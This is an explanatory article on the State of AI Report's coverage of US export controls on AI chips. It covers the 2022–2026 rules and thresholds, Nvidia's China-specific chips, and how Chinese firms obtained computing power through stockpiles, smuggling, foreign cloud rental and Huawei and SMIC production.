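# The State of AI Report on US chip export controls and the US–China AI contest

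## The report, its authors and why AI chips became a matter of state

The State of AI Report is a free annual slide deck on artificial intelligence (AI). The investor Nathan Benaich has published it since 2018, working with Ian Hogarth, an entrepreneur and investor, until 2022. It regularly covers the contest between the United States and China over AI, particularly the US export controls on advanced chips. Export controls are government rules that forbid the sale of listed goods or technology abroad, or require a licence for it. The main controls on AI chips date from October 2022, the same month that year's edition came out.

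A current edition has sections on research, industry, politics, safety and predictions. The early ones had a section on talent and none on safety. Slides on chips turn up under both industry and politics. According to Air Street Capital's *State of AI Report* reference page, anyone may reuse the deck with attribution, and since 2025 it has included a survey of more than 1,200 people who work with AI. The deck has also grown, from 114 pages in 2022 to 313 in 2025. Air Street Capital published the 2026 edition, the ninth, on October 8. (Readers who look up a slide in the 2025 PDF should add one: slide 192 is on page 193.)

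### Authors, reviewers and interests

Benaich trained as a cancer researcher and has invested in AI companies since 2013. His venture capital firm, Air Street Capital, invests between $500,000 and $10 million at a time in young companies in the US and Europe, in fields that include developer tools, biotech, security and defence. Hogarth was also an investor, with stakes in more than 100 start-ups according to slide 2 of Hogarth and Benaich's *State of AI Report* (2021). He then left the report to lead the UK government's AI safety taskforce, according to Data Phoenix's *The state of the State of AI report compiles half a decade* (2023). Benaich has been the sole named author since, with support from his firm's team.

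The project's own description, State of AI Report's *About the State of AI*, presents the report as independent, and Air Street Capital says this is because no AI vendor or laboratory sponsors it. Benaich nevertheless invests in AI companies. His launch essay, *State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026), argues that robotics is nearing a breakthrough, says he sees this through his investments in Sereact, Wayve, Black Forest Labs and Odyssey, and describes results from two of them. The essay names these investments, whereas DeepLearning.AI's review of the previous edition, *The Year AI Went Industrial* (2025), notes that Benaich acknowledges conflicts of interest but does not specify them. Dubach (2025), in *The State of AI Report 2025*, expects considerable bias from an investor in AI companies and cites the survey's finding that 95% of professionals use AI at work or home. This criticism is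 fair if readers apply the figure to the whole workforce, but Benaich (2025), in *State of AI Report 2025*, describes the respondents as engaged practitioners, not the general population.

It is hard to say how these interests might bias the report's treatment of chip controls. An investor in defence companies probably gains when governments see AI as a contest with China, but an investor in start-ups that train models or sell to Chinese customers may lose from the resulting policy. It is therefore more sensible to check each slide than to discount them all by a fixed amount.

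Outsiders review the deck before publication. On slide 4 of the 2020 *State of AI Report*, Hogarth and Benaich (2020) thank nine reviewers, among them the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and Jeff Ding, a scholar of Chinese AI. For 2026 the firm advertised for a research assistant to work about 30 days between July and September, for up to $3,000. The duties included drafting slides, fact-checking and coordinating peer review. This review is a quick, friendly reading by experts rather than the refereeing done by a scientific journal.

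Benaich (2024), in *State of AI Report 2024*, calls the deck "a compilation of the most interesting things we've seen". Most slides summarise what other people have reported, so their figures depend on the sources used that year. For example, the 2018 edition put China's chip imports at $260 billion a year, and the 2020 edition put them at $200 billion (slide 157). The 2021 edition gave $350 billion for 2020, a rise of 14.6% (slide 118), which implies about $305 billion for 2019. The $200 billion figure is inconsistent with those in both the 2018 and 2021 editions. It may have come from an older source or a narrower definition of a chip, but a reader who needs the number has to check the trade statistics.

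### Why training takes thousands of linked chips

Current AI models are neural networks with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. To train one, a computer runs examples through the network, measures the error, adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce it, and repeats this millions of times. Nearly all of this work is multiplying large grids of numbers. Most of the multiplications don't depend on one another, so a chip that does thousands at once finishes far sooner than one that does them in turn. Engineers developed one such chip, the graphics processing unit (GPU), to draw images on screens, and it happened to suit neural networks.

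A single GPU is still much too slow for a large model and has too little memory to hold it. Engineers therefore divide the training examples, or the model itself, among many chips, which exchange results as they work. Benaich and Hogarth (2018), in *State of AI*, showed a case in which 32 GPUs reached the same accuracy 25 times faster than one GPU, so each chip delivered about 78% of what it would have alone. Much of the loss in such systems comes from chips waiting for one another, so the speed of the links between chips matters as well as the speed of the chips.

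Google's 2020 translation model, with 600 billion parameters, took about five days to train on 2,048 cores of the company's own AI chip, the TPU. On slide 18 of that year's edition, Hogarth and Benaich put this as equivalent to 22 years on a single core. Installations are now far larger. Colossus 1, a cluster built by Elon Musk's company xAI, has 200,000 GPUs. Epoch AI's *AI Supercomputers* defines such installations as systems of many processors that work together efficiently, and lists "GPU clusters" as another name for them.

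A limit on chips affects some users much more than others. A university with a few dozen GPUs can still do research and run existing models. A company that wants to train a leading model needs tens of thousands of them in one place, and an order of that size is hard to hide or replace.

### A supply chain with few suppliers

Most of these chips come from Nvidia, a Californian company that designs GPUs but does not manufacture them. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes Nvidia's most advanced products, using machines it buys abroad. The machine that prints the finest patterns on silicon uses extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML of the Netherlands sells it. Hogarth and Benaich wrote on slide 114 of the 2021 edition that the machine has more than 100,000 parts, costs $150 million and takes 40 freight containers to ship. Other essential tools come from American and Japanese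 firms, and South Korean companies make much of the fast memory that sits beside the processor.

According to slide 159 of the 2020 edition, American firms design over half the world's advanced chips, but American factories do only 12% of the manufacturing. In Washington, that low share was an argument for subsidies. But a government that controls chip design and tools can deny chips to others without manufacturing them itself.

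The simplest measure is to forbid Nvidia to sell a given product to China. The Commerce Department, which writes and enforces the chip controls, can do this because Nvidia is a US company. China might then design its own chips and have TSMC make them, but TSMC's factories use American tools, and Washington can require a licence from any foreign manufacturer that uses them. The remaining option is production inside China, which also requires chipmaking machines. American toolmakers fall under US rules directly, whereas for ASML's machines Washington depends largely on the cooperation of the Dutch government.

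The licence rule for foreign manufacturers had its major test in 2020, against the Chinese telecoms company Huawei. TSMC made Huawei's Kirin phone processors. The rule required foreign companies using US chipmaking equipment to get a US licence before supplying certain chips to Huawei, and TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders on 15 May. Hogarth and Benaich reported on slide 154 that Huawei expected its supply to run out by mid-September and was trying to move production to the Shanghai manufacturer Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC). The US then restricted SMIC too. SMIC could not have replaced TSMC anyway, as TSMC spent as much on research and development as SMIC earned in revenue.

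No country can quickly buy self-sufficiency in chips. In the 2021 edition (slide 113), Hogarth and Benaich counted more than 50 points in the supply chain where one region accounts for at least 65% of world supply. They put the upfront cost of self-sufficiency at over $1 trillion, while the US and Europe together had set aside $200 billion. China has tried hardest, and in testimony to a US House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan described a Chinese effort to localise nearly every major segment of the chain in the face of the American controls.

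### Coverage before 2022

In the first edition, the dispute was still about who could own chip companies. Benaich and Hogarth showed that the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign takeovers, had played a part in blocking two semiconductor deals within a year. They attributed American worries to the size of China's import bill and its purchases of foreign chip companies. They also predicted that within twelve months, access to Taiwanese and South Korean semiconductor companies would become an explicit part of the trade war between America and China.

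The forecast did not come true in time, and in 2019 Benaich and Hogarth graded it a miss. The main US controls came three years later. The State of AI Report (2026) accuracy page, their own audit of their forecasts, treats the case as a matter of timing, since chips were at the centre of US export policy by 2022. The forecast could be considered vindicated earlier, by the Huawei rule of May 2020, which came less than two years after it. That rule dealt only with access to a Taiwanese chipmaker. It concerned one Chinese company rather than the whole country, but the mechanism was the one Benaich and Hogarth had in mind.

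By 2020 the report had several slides on semiconductors, covering Huawei, TSMC's importance to American strategy, a new $29 billion Chinese state fund for chips, and the hiring of more than 100 TSMC engineers by two Chinese start-ups. The 2021 edition dealt more with the pandemic shortage and plans for new factories in the US and Europe. The coverage concerned semiconductors in general, for phones and cars as much as for data centres, and AI chips were a small part of it.

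### The Compute Index

Air Street Press' *91% of AI papers used NVIDIA in 2024* describes how the project launched its own dataset, the Compute Index, with the 2022 edition, working with the data company Zeta Alpha. The index tracks the largest public and private GPU clusters and counts how many AI research papers name each kind of chip, which is a rough measure of what researchers use. In the mid-2026 update, Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), Nvidia had about 91% of a projected 49,339 mentions for the year. Huawei's Ascend 910, the main Chinese rival in the count, rose from 137 mentions to 213, less than half a percent of the total.

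That count does not show Huawei's share of the Chinese market, because it omits companies that keep their work private, and laboratories with chips they were not supposed to have would have reason not to name them in print. The cluster figures are also incomplete. According to the notes to the State of AI Report's *Compute Index* (2026), counts for national supercomputers are exact, those for large companies are estimates, and the chart of Nvidia's Grace-Blackwell systems leaves out parts bound for China or under export restrictions. The index is therefore more useful for judging Nvidia's dominance than for estimating China's computing power.

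### How the forecasts are graded

Each edition ends with about ten forecasts for the next twelve months, and the authors grade them a year later. A hit means the event happened as described. A partial means the forecast had the right direction but failed on a specific condition, such as the size of the event or the company responsible. Everything else is a miss. As of the 2026 edition, the authors had graded 69 forecasts as 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses. The hit rate is 48%, or 57% if a partial counts as half a hit.

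Whether 48% is good depends on how hard the forecasts were, and outsiders disagree about that. Reviewers at DeepLearning.AI found most of the 2025 forecasts unsurprising. *2025 State of AI Report and Predictions* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, called them aggressive and cited an estimate by OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro that about 3.1 of the ten would come true. The authors later gave themselves two hits, five partial hits and three misses, which suggests the forecasts were not so easy.

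The authors also grade their own predictions. They publish a reason with every verdict and promise on the audit page that they never edit the original wording. The scorecard, State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), has at least one exception. A 2023 forecast about a large AI company and a maker of chips for running models now reads "acquires or builds", with a note that the 2024 deck broadened the wording. The authors marked it correct because cloud companies were building their own chips.

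Geopolitics forecasts scored 38% in the July 2026 audit, the joint lowest of any topic, with partials given half credit. The score rests on four forecasts, of which one was a hit, one a partial and two were misses. It would have been 63% if one of the misses had been a hit. The four forecasts were about a research breakthrough in China, a blocked takeover of a machine-learning company, money for Chinese and European defence start-ups, and a sovereign investment in an American AI laboratory. None concerned export controls. The 2018 forecast on chip access is listed under hardware, and the later forecast that a Chinese laboratory would top a major leaderboard is listed under research.

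## US rules and the Nvidia chips designed to comply with them

US export controls require a seller to get a licence from the Commerce Department before shipping AI chips that meet certain technical specifications to China. For most of the period since 2022, the department has refused these licences by default. Nvidia has repeatedly designed chips that fall just short of the specifications and so need no licence, and the department has responded by changing the specifications or by writing to Nvidia directly. Because the State of AI Report comes out once a year, several editions described rules that changed within days or weeks of publication.

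### The letter of August 2022

The first restriction on these chips came in letters to individual companies. In late August 2022, the Commerce Department ordered Nvidia to stop selling the A100, its most important chip, to Chinese customers. According to The Wire China's *The AI Lockout* (2023), the order threatened hundreds of millions of dollars in sales that quarter, and Nvidia's share price fell 6%. Nvidia also warned that the lost sales could slow development of the H100, the A100's successor. Such a letter takes effect immediately and needs no public consultation, but it binds only the company that receives it.

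Benaich and Hogarth's State of AI (2022) reported on slide 91 that Washington had told Nvidia and its American rival AMD to stop exporting their latest AI chips to China, and that both would have to hand over shipment statistics and customer lists. The slide lists the AMD chips as the "M100 and M200". AMD itself said at the time that it expected to lose sales of its MI250 but not of the older, weaker MI100.

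As evidence of military use, the same slide cited a study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) of 24 contracts that Chinese military units and state-owned defence companies awarded in 2020. American companies had designed nearly all of the 97 AI chips in those contracts. The sample is small, and it is better evidence of which chips the Chinese military preferred than of how many it was buying.

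The CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 provided $53 billion for American semiconductor research and manufacturing, plus a 25% tax credit, and companies that took the money could not expand in China for ten years. The heading of slide 90 in *State of AI Report 2022* gives $250 billion for semiconductors, which is closer to the total for the whole Act, most of it for general scientific research. Benaich and Hogarth (2022) caution that subsidies can influence where companies build factories but cannot deliver the output straight away.

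### The rule of October 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022), the part of the Commerce Department responsible for export controls, put a much broader rule on public display on Friday 7 October and formally published it on the 13th. The 2022 edition came out on 11 October, but its politics slides did not mention the rule, probably because Benaich and Hogarth had already finished the deck. Less than four weeks later, in Air Street Press' *State of AI newsletter November 2022* (2022), Benaich and a colleague, Othmane Sebbouh, called the rule "perhaps the most important geopolitical AI news to date".

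The rule applied to every seller and to any present or future chip that met the specifications. It covered all customers in China, including American companies with data centres there. It also required TSMC to get a licence before making such chips for any Chinese designer, as the 2020 rule had done for Huawei. Other parts restricted chipmaking machines and required Americans to get a licence before helping Chinese factories make advanced chips.

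The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) argued that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and monitor its citizens. The bureau announced that it would review most licence applications under a presumption of denial, which meant refusing them unless the applicant gave it a reason not to.

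A chip needed a licence only if it met two conditions together. One was processing power: the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers processed, had to come to 4,800 or more. The other was the speed at which the chip exchanged data with other chips, which had to be at least 600 gigabytes per second, as ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) sets out. (The bureau gave the processing score its present name, total processing performance, a year later.)

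Multiplying by bit length stops manufacturers from getting a more favorable score by choosing which bit length to report. A chip can typically do twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, so its score is about the same either way.

The A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and 312 × 16 = 4,992, which is 4% above the processing threshold. Its transfer speed of 600 gigabytes per second is exactly at the transfer threshold. These close matches suggest that officials drew up the rule with this chip in mind.

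Nvidia responded with the A800, which has the same processing score of 4,992 but a lower transfer speed of 400 gigabytes per second. Since the chip no longer met both conditions, Nvidia could sell it in China without a licence. It later made the same change to the H100 and called the result the H800. The slower link mainly slows training, although engineers can recover some of the loss by arranging the work so that the chips communicate less.

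The rule could also require a licence for weaker chips if the buyer wanted them for a supercomputer. The Bureau of Industry and Security defined a supercomputer as a system capable of 100 quadrillion operations per second on 64-bit numbers, or 200 quadrillion on 32-bit numbers, within 41,600 cubic feet. In principle, a large, compact cluster of A800s could qualify. A year later the bureau asked the public whether ordinary commercial data centres were starting to meet the definition.

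### The 2023 edition

Air Street Capital described the A800 and H800 on slide 82 of the 2023 edition, published on 12 October. It cited Nvidia's finance chief as saying that China had historically accounted for 20–25% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, which explains why the company redesigned its products. Intel had also made a compliant version of its Gaudi 2 chip. The slide's heading includes AMD among the makers of such chips, but according to the text below it, AMD had only said it intended to make one.

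The slide's chronology is unreliable. It dates the controls to late August 2022, when the A100 and H100 supposedly joined the Commerce Department's control list, and leaves out the October rule. This conflates the August letters to Nvidia and AMD with a rule that covered the whole industry and, unlike the letters, affected Chinese chip designers' access to TSMC. The slide also has Nvidia advertising the A800 and H800 by November 2022, but Nvidia did not reveal the H800 until March 2023.

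Slide 128 covers restrictions by two US allies. Japan had tightened its limits on chipmaking equipment, including equipment for less advanced chips, and the Netherlands had widened its restrictions on deep ultraviolet lithography machines, the generation before extreme ultraviolet ones. Both measures apply to machines rather than finished chips because Washington needed its allies' cooperation to restrict the machines.

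On the same slide, Air Street Capital interpreted US policy as having shifted from slowing China's technological progress to degrading its capabilities. The official aim, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), was to restrict exports that would advance China's military modernisation and surveillance, without unduly interfering with trade. A rule that covers every buyer in China also restrains civilian companies, but denying buyers new chips slows their progress rather than reducing the capabilities they already have. The limits on American support for Chinese factories fit the word "degrade" better, because they took away help that those factories already had.

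### The rule of October 2023

In its summary on slide 8, Air Street Capital called the new chips "export control-proof alternatives". Five days later, on 17 October 2023, the Commerce Department announced a revised rule that dropped the transfer test, which CSET points out Nvidia had designed its Chinese products around. The processing threshold stayed at 4,800, so the A800, at 4,992, and the H800, at about 15,800, now needed a licence.

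The rule was due to take effect on 17 November. Companies had asked for longer notice, and the Bureau of Industry and Security replied that a six-month delay to the 2022 rule would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile. But on 23 October the government told Nvidia that the restrictions on its most powerful data-centre chips applied immediately.

Removing the transfer test left only a processing threshold, so a manufacturer could sell several small chips that together did the work of a forbidden one. The law firm Baker McKenzie explains that the department added a measure called performance density to prevent this. It is the processing score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. If Nvidia had cut an A100, which measures 826 square millimetres, in half, each half would have scored 2,496, far below the 4,800 threshold, but its density would still have been about 6.0. The new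 rule required a licence for any chip with a score of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92, so both halves would have needed one.

The department also set a band below this level for data-centre chips. According to Export Compliance Daily, it covers chips with a score from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or a score of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

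Nvidia then designed the H20 to avoid all of these limits. It performs 148 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a score of 148 × 16 = 2,368, just below the 2,400 limit. Nvidia used the same 814-square-millimetre piece of silicon as in the H100 but disabled much of its processing power. This keeps the density at about 2.9, below the 3.2 limit for chips with that score. Because the transfer test no longer existed, Nvidia could give the H20 the H100's full transfer speed of 900 gigabytes per second.

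| Chip | Processing score | Transfer speed (GB/s) | Performance density | Licence for China, 2022 thresholds | Licence for China, 2023 thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | No | Yes |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | 19.4 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | No | No |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 900 | 19.4 | Yes | Yes |

The H20 was poor for training compared with the H800 but good for running finished models, which depends heavily on how fast a chip can read its memory. None of the thresholds was based on memory speed.

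The 2023 rule applied to some chips for video games but not others. A chip that its maker neither designs nor markets for data centres is exempt unless its processing score reaches 4,800. This is why CSET lists high-performing gaming chips among those covered, while Baker McKenzie writes that the rule excluded certain high-end ones.

The department also extended the licence requirement to dozens of other countries, and to companies with headquarters or a parent in China, wherever they operate. Otherwise a Chinese company could have ordered the chips through a foreign subsidiary. The department would normally approve sales to most other buyers in the added countries.

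The Bureau of Industry and Security also asked engineers to suggest chip designs that could not be used for large-scale training. In its example, up to 256 chips would exchange data quickly among themselves but could send or receive no more than one gigabyte per second outside the group. That would have made transfer speed the deciding factor again, this time with the limit built into the hardware.

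### The H20 and the 2025 reversals

The October 2023 thresholds were still in force when the 2024 edition appeared on 10 October 2024. One of its key findings, according to Air Street Capital, was that US sanctions had a limited effect on Chinese laboratories. In December 2024 the Commerce Department restricted the fast memory that sits beside AI processors, and in mid-January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, it issued two more rules within 48 hours.

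The AI Diffusion Rule divided countries into three groups and would have limited how many advanced chips most of them could buy. The Trump administration withdrew it in May, before companies had to comply. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) made chip factories and packaging companies check more carefully whom they were working for. The bureau had to correct the rule's entry for AI chips within a month.

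In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it would need a licence for the H20, even though the chip complied with the thresholds, and for any other chip with comparable memory or transfer speed. Memory and transfer speed were the H20's two remaining strengths. Nvidia expected the decision to cost it up to $5.5 billion, mostly in unsold stock and purchase commitments. In July it announced that the government had promised to grant the licences. In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from selling the H20 and AMD's MI308 in China.

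The deal was unusual, and its legality was doubtful. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 forbids the government from charging a fee for considering a licence application, and the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Critics also asked how a payment could make a dangerous sale safe. The administration replied that the H20 was no longer an advanced chip, and that selling it would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. That is a coherent argument for allowing the sales, but it doesn't explain why the government should take a 15% cut.

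In July 2025, the same wish to keep other countries using American technology led President Trump to order the government to promote exports of complete American AI packages. These include chips, models, software, applications and standards (2025 edition, slide 192). The Diffusion Rule, issued six months earlier, would have rationed chips to many of the countries that Washington now wanted as customers. Benaich notes that a country could get data centres on its own territory this way and still depend on foreign suppliers for the other layers of the technology.

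### The H200 and the rules of 2026

On 9 October, the day the 2025 edition came out, China announced broad new export controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets, electronics and weapons. The consultancy DGA Group's *2026 AI Decrypted Report* (2026) attributes a partial rollback of American controls to this pressure. In November, for example, Washington suspended a new rule for a year. The rule had extended its trade blacklist to subsidiaries of the companies on it.

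The larger change came on 8 December 2025, two months after the edition, when Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China and that the government would take 25%. Nvidia could now apply to sell a much stronger chip than those it had spent three years making to comply with the rules. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory. Its processing score is more than three times the 4,800 threshold and nearly seven times the H20's.

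The Commerce Department put this into a rule in January 2026. The rule kept the same thresholds, but officials would now review applications case by case, instead of presuming denial, if the chip had a processing score below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200, at about 15,800 and 4,800, is within both limits, as is the H20. Nvidia's newer B200, at about 36,000 and 8,000, exceeds both, so the presumption of denial remained for chips of its class.

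The seller must also certify that American customers have enough supply, limit its shipments to China to half the volume it ships to the US, and have the chips tested by an independent laboratory in the US. Because the chips enter the US for testing, the government can collect its 25% as an import tariff, which avoids the constitutional ban on taxing exports.

These terms are as of January 2026. Washington changed its position on the H20 three times between April and August 2025, so anyone who needs the terms for a later month will need to check the regulations themselves.

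### The June 2026 directive on models

In the launch essay for the 2026 edition, Benaich uses a directive about models as his main example of American control over AI, and does not discuss chip sales to China. In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals, including those living in the US, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models made by the American company Anthropic. Anthropic complied by suspending both for all users, presumably because it could not quickly check everyone's nationality, and announced on 1 July that it had restored access.

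The earlier Diffusion Rule would have required licences to export the parameters of the most advanced closed models, but it never took effect. US law can treat giving technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. The 2022 rule on AI chips exempted such cases, but the June directive did not, and it applied to citizens of allied countries as well as to Chinese citizens.

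Benaich concludes that Washington could immediately withdraw access to critical technology. The suspension of Fable 5 lasted less than a month, so it is better evidence of what the government can do than of a settled policy. Customers lost Fable 5 as soon as Anthropic switched it off, whereas a Chinese company that bought A800s in early 2023 could keep using them after the chip rules changed that October.

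## How Chinese companies obtained computing power

New controls did not apply to chips already in China, so Chinese companies had good reason to buy early. They also bought the weaker chips that Nvidia designed for them, acquired smuggled ones, rented chips in other countries and increasingly turned to Chinese suppliers. The 2023 edition covered these routes in a few bullet points. Air Street Press gave a fuller account in *The State of AI China*, an essay from mid-2024, when the firm was starting to collect material for that year's edition.

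### Stockpiles and legal purchases

Chinese companies stockpiled chips openly. According to Air Street Press, Tencent and the start-up 01.AI both advertised the size of their reserves in late 2023, and the Commerce Department had often signalled new restrictions months in advance. According to the same essay, a GPU can last for close to a decade. Old chips also stay useful. On slide 77 of the 2023 edition, Air Street Capital found that Nvidia's V100, released in 2017, was still the chip that AI research papers named most often. But most of those papers don't involve training a leading model, and a company that does train one needs more computing power every year.

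The 2023 edition gives two figures for Chinese orders that are hard to reconcile. Air Street Capital wrote on slide 82 that "the likes of ByteDance and Baidu" had ordered more than $1 billion of A800s and H800s. On slide 131, it wrote that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had already spent $9 billion on Nvidia orders for delivery in 2023 and 2024. The Financial Times had reported in August 2023 that those four companies had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips, including about $1 billion for some 100,000 A800s due that year and $4 billion for GPUs due in 2024.

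The total to use is $5 billion. Slide 82 is compatible with it if the $1 billion covers only the 2023 deliveries. The $9 billion on slide 131 is too high, and may come from counting the $4 billion twice. "Spent" is also too strong for orders. The October 2023 rule then required a licence for the A800 and H800, so Nvidia could not deliver those due in 2024 without one.

The H20 then took their place. Air Street Press cited a forecast of $12 billion in H20 sales for 2024 and called the lack of controls on the chip an apparent oversight. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* puts legal deliveries that year at about one million Nvidia GPUs, compared with 200,000 Huawei Ascend 910Bs. If nearly all the Nvidia GPUs were H20s, the sales forecast implies a plausible price of about $12,000 per chip.

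The essay describes the A800 as running at roughly 70% of the A100's speed, but that figure applies only to the link between chips, not to how fast they calculate. It argues more persuasively that small laboratories and start-ups lost more than large companies did, because Nvidia charged a premium for its compliant chips and Chinese cloud companies rationed what they had.

Foreign chips were still Chinese companies' largest source of computing power in 2025. Particle.news' *Chinese AI Chipmakers Take 41% of Market in 2025* summarises figures from the research firm IDC, obtained by Reuters. Nvidia supplied about 55% of the roughly four million AI accelerator cards shipped in China that year, and AMD supplied about 4%. These are shares of the number of cards, and the average Nvidia card is probably more powerful than the average Chinese one.

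### Smuggled chips

On slide 82 of the 2023 edition, Air Street Capital mentioned reports of a growing illicit trade in A100s and H100s but said it was much smaller than the legal orders. A year later, Air Street Press thought the black market might cover small shortfalls but could hardly supply a large cluster, mainly because resellers could not get enough chips during a worldwide shortage.

Court cases have since shown larger quantities. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a case involving the export or attempted export of at least $160 million of Nvidia H100s and H200s. In July 2025 the Financial Times had reported that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips reached China in the three months after Washington stopped sales of the H20.

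Estimates for the whole trade are much larger. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. (An H100-equivalent is the processing power of one Nvidia H100, so a weaker chip counts as a fraction of one.) The median would be about a third of China's total computing power.

At around $30,000 per H100, the Texas case involved about 5,000 chips, less than 1% of the median estimate. Prosecutions therefore prove that smuggling happens but are a poor guide to its scale. The estimate itself depends on a model with a wide range of error. Epoch AI says its median is somewhat higher than the estimates from CNAS, a Washington think tank, and the newsletter ChinaTalk, but within their margins of error. Trade statistics give some independent support. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports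 from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, though mismatched trade records can have innocent causes.

Even the low end of Epoch's range is far larger than the small shortfalls Air Street Capital described. That description was reasonable for 2023, when legal A800s and H800s met most of the demand, but the 2024 essay underestimated how much the trade would grow.

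### Renting chips abroad

A company can train a model on chips it doesn't possess by sending its program and data to a data centre in another country, paying for the computing time and downloading the finished model. The chips don't cross a border, so the rules on exporting them don't directly apply.

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was renting Nvidia's most powerful chips in the United States from the American company Oracle, according to Air Street Press. Alibaba and Tencent were also discussing clusters there. Air Street Press points out that Washington could have stopped these deals but chose not to, perhaps to avoid retaliation or to spare American businesses. This is the strongest part of the essay's argument, because officials can see rentals from a large American company more easily than smuggling.

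Sources disagree about how far the law has changed since. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* says export controls have expanded to cover remote cloud services. Epoch AI writes that Chinese customers may generally use computing power outside China, subject to restrictions on certain uses and checks against sanctions lists. Both can be right if the controls apply to particular customers and purposes but not to ordinary commercial renting. Epoch's statement is more specific and is the better guide for a typical Chinese AI company.

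On 1 June 2026 the Commerce Department issued guidance that its chip licensing rules apply to any company with its headquarters or parent in China, including subsidiaries abroad. The October 2023 rule already covered such companies, so the guidance is better understood as a reminder or a sign of stricter enforcement, although the blog Smart AI Trends (2026) presents it as closing a loophole. The guidance concerns chips that a Chinese subsidiary buys, so it does not prevent the subsidiary from renting chips from a foreign owner.

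The House Select Committee on the CCP, a US congressional committee that favours tighter controls, argues that China could not have a competitive AI industry without several kinds of foreign supply, including access to restricted chips in third-country clouds. Nobody has published a reliable total for this rented capacity. Epoch leaves it out of its smuggling estimate, so figures for chips inside China understate what Chinese companies can use. Rented capacity is less secure than owned chips because the cloud's owner or its government can cut it off at any time.

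### Huawei's phone and the older machines

In August 2023 Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with an advanced processor, the Kirin 9000S, that SMIC had made in China. Air Street Capital cautioned against taking this as proof that the sanctions were failing, as some commentators had (2023 edition, slide 130). SMIC had reached 7 nanometres using deep ultraviolet machines it already owned, which was not necessarily surprising, and it was still about five years behind TSMC. It might find 5 nanometres harder, and American officials doubted that it could make the Kirin 9000S in large numbers.

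A lithography machine prints a chip's circuits by shining light through a patterned mask. Deep ultraviolet light has a wavelength of 193 nanometres, too long to print the finest lines of a 7-nanometre chip in one exposure. A factory can split the pattern into several coarser ones and print them in turn, placing the lines of one between those of another. TSMC made its first 7-nanometre chips this way in 2018. Extreme ultraviolet light, at 13.5 nanometres, can print the same pattern in fewer steps.

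The extra steps take time on expensive machines, so the factory finishes fewer wafers (the silicon discs it cuts into chips) each day. Every exposure must also line up with the previous one to within a few nanometres, and each adds a chance of a defect. This lowers the yield, the share of chips that work.

Low yield is a much bigger problem for AI chips than for phone chips because AI chips are larger. If defects fall at random, the yield is approximately e^(−AD), where A is the chip's area and D is the average number of defects per unit of area. If 80% of chips work at 100 square millimetres, about the size of a phone processor, then at the same defect rate the yield is 0.8⁴, or 41%, at 400 square millimetres and about 23% at 665. The Ascend 910C, Huawei's best AI chip of 2025, contains two pieces of silicon of about 665 square millimetres each. According to Epoch AI, Huawei reduced the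 pieces to about 400 square millimetres each in the next chip, the Ascend 950, probably for this reason.

Reported yields are consistent with this arithmetic. Air Street Press wrote in 2024 that 80% of Ascend 910Bs were defective. The consultancy Sinolytics gives an early estimate of 20% for the 910C's yield and a later one of nearly 40%. The Ascend line first became profitable at the higher yield.

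SMIC has improved since 2023 but has not caught up with TSMC. Epoch AI estimates that SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors per square millimetre, half the density of the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its newest chips. SMIC's next process should be only about 20% denser. Epoch expects that SMIC, without extreme ultraviolet machines, will get no further than the equivalent of 5 nanometres before the end of the decade. Slide 130 was right to be cautious about SMIC's next process and its production volume.

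### Chinese AI chips and the memory shortage

Air Street Press went further than the 2023 edition, writing that critics who expected sanctions to spur Chinese chip innovation had been "flatly proven wrong". It blamed corruption in the state subsidies and cited lay-offs at recently fashionable chip companies. That verdict was premature, as Chinese suppliers took about 41% of the 2025 market by IDC's count. Huawei led them with 812,000 chips. Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, shipped about 265,000, and Baidu's Kunlunxin and the specialist chipmaker Cambricon shipped about 116,000 each.

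In the 2025 edition, Benaich described China as pursuing domestic capability. Investors were by then very optimistic about this effort. According to Caixin Global's *Year in Review* (2026), Cambricon's shares rose about 500%, taking its market value above 660 billion yuan ($94 billion). For a time, Cambricon had the highest share price on China's domestic market. Its valuation was very high for a company that shipped 116,000 chips in the year, and mostly reflects investors' belief that the government would keep Nvidia out.

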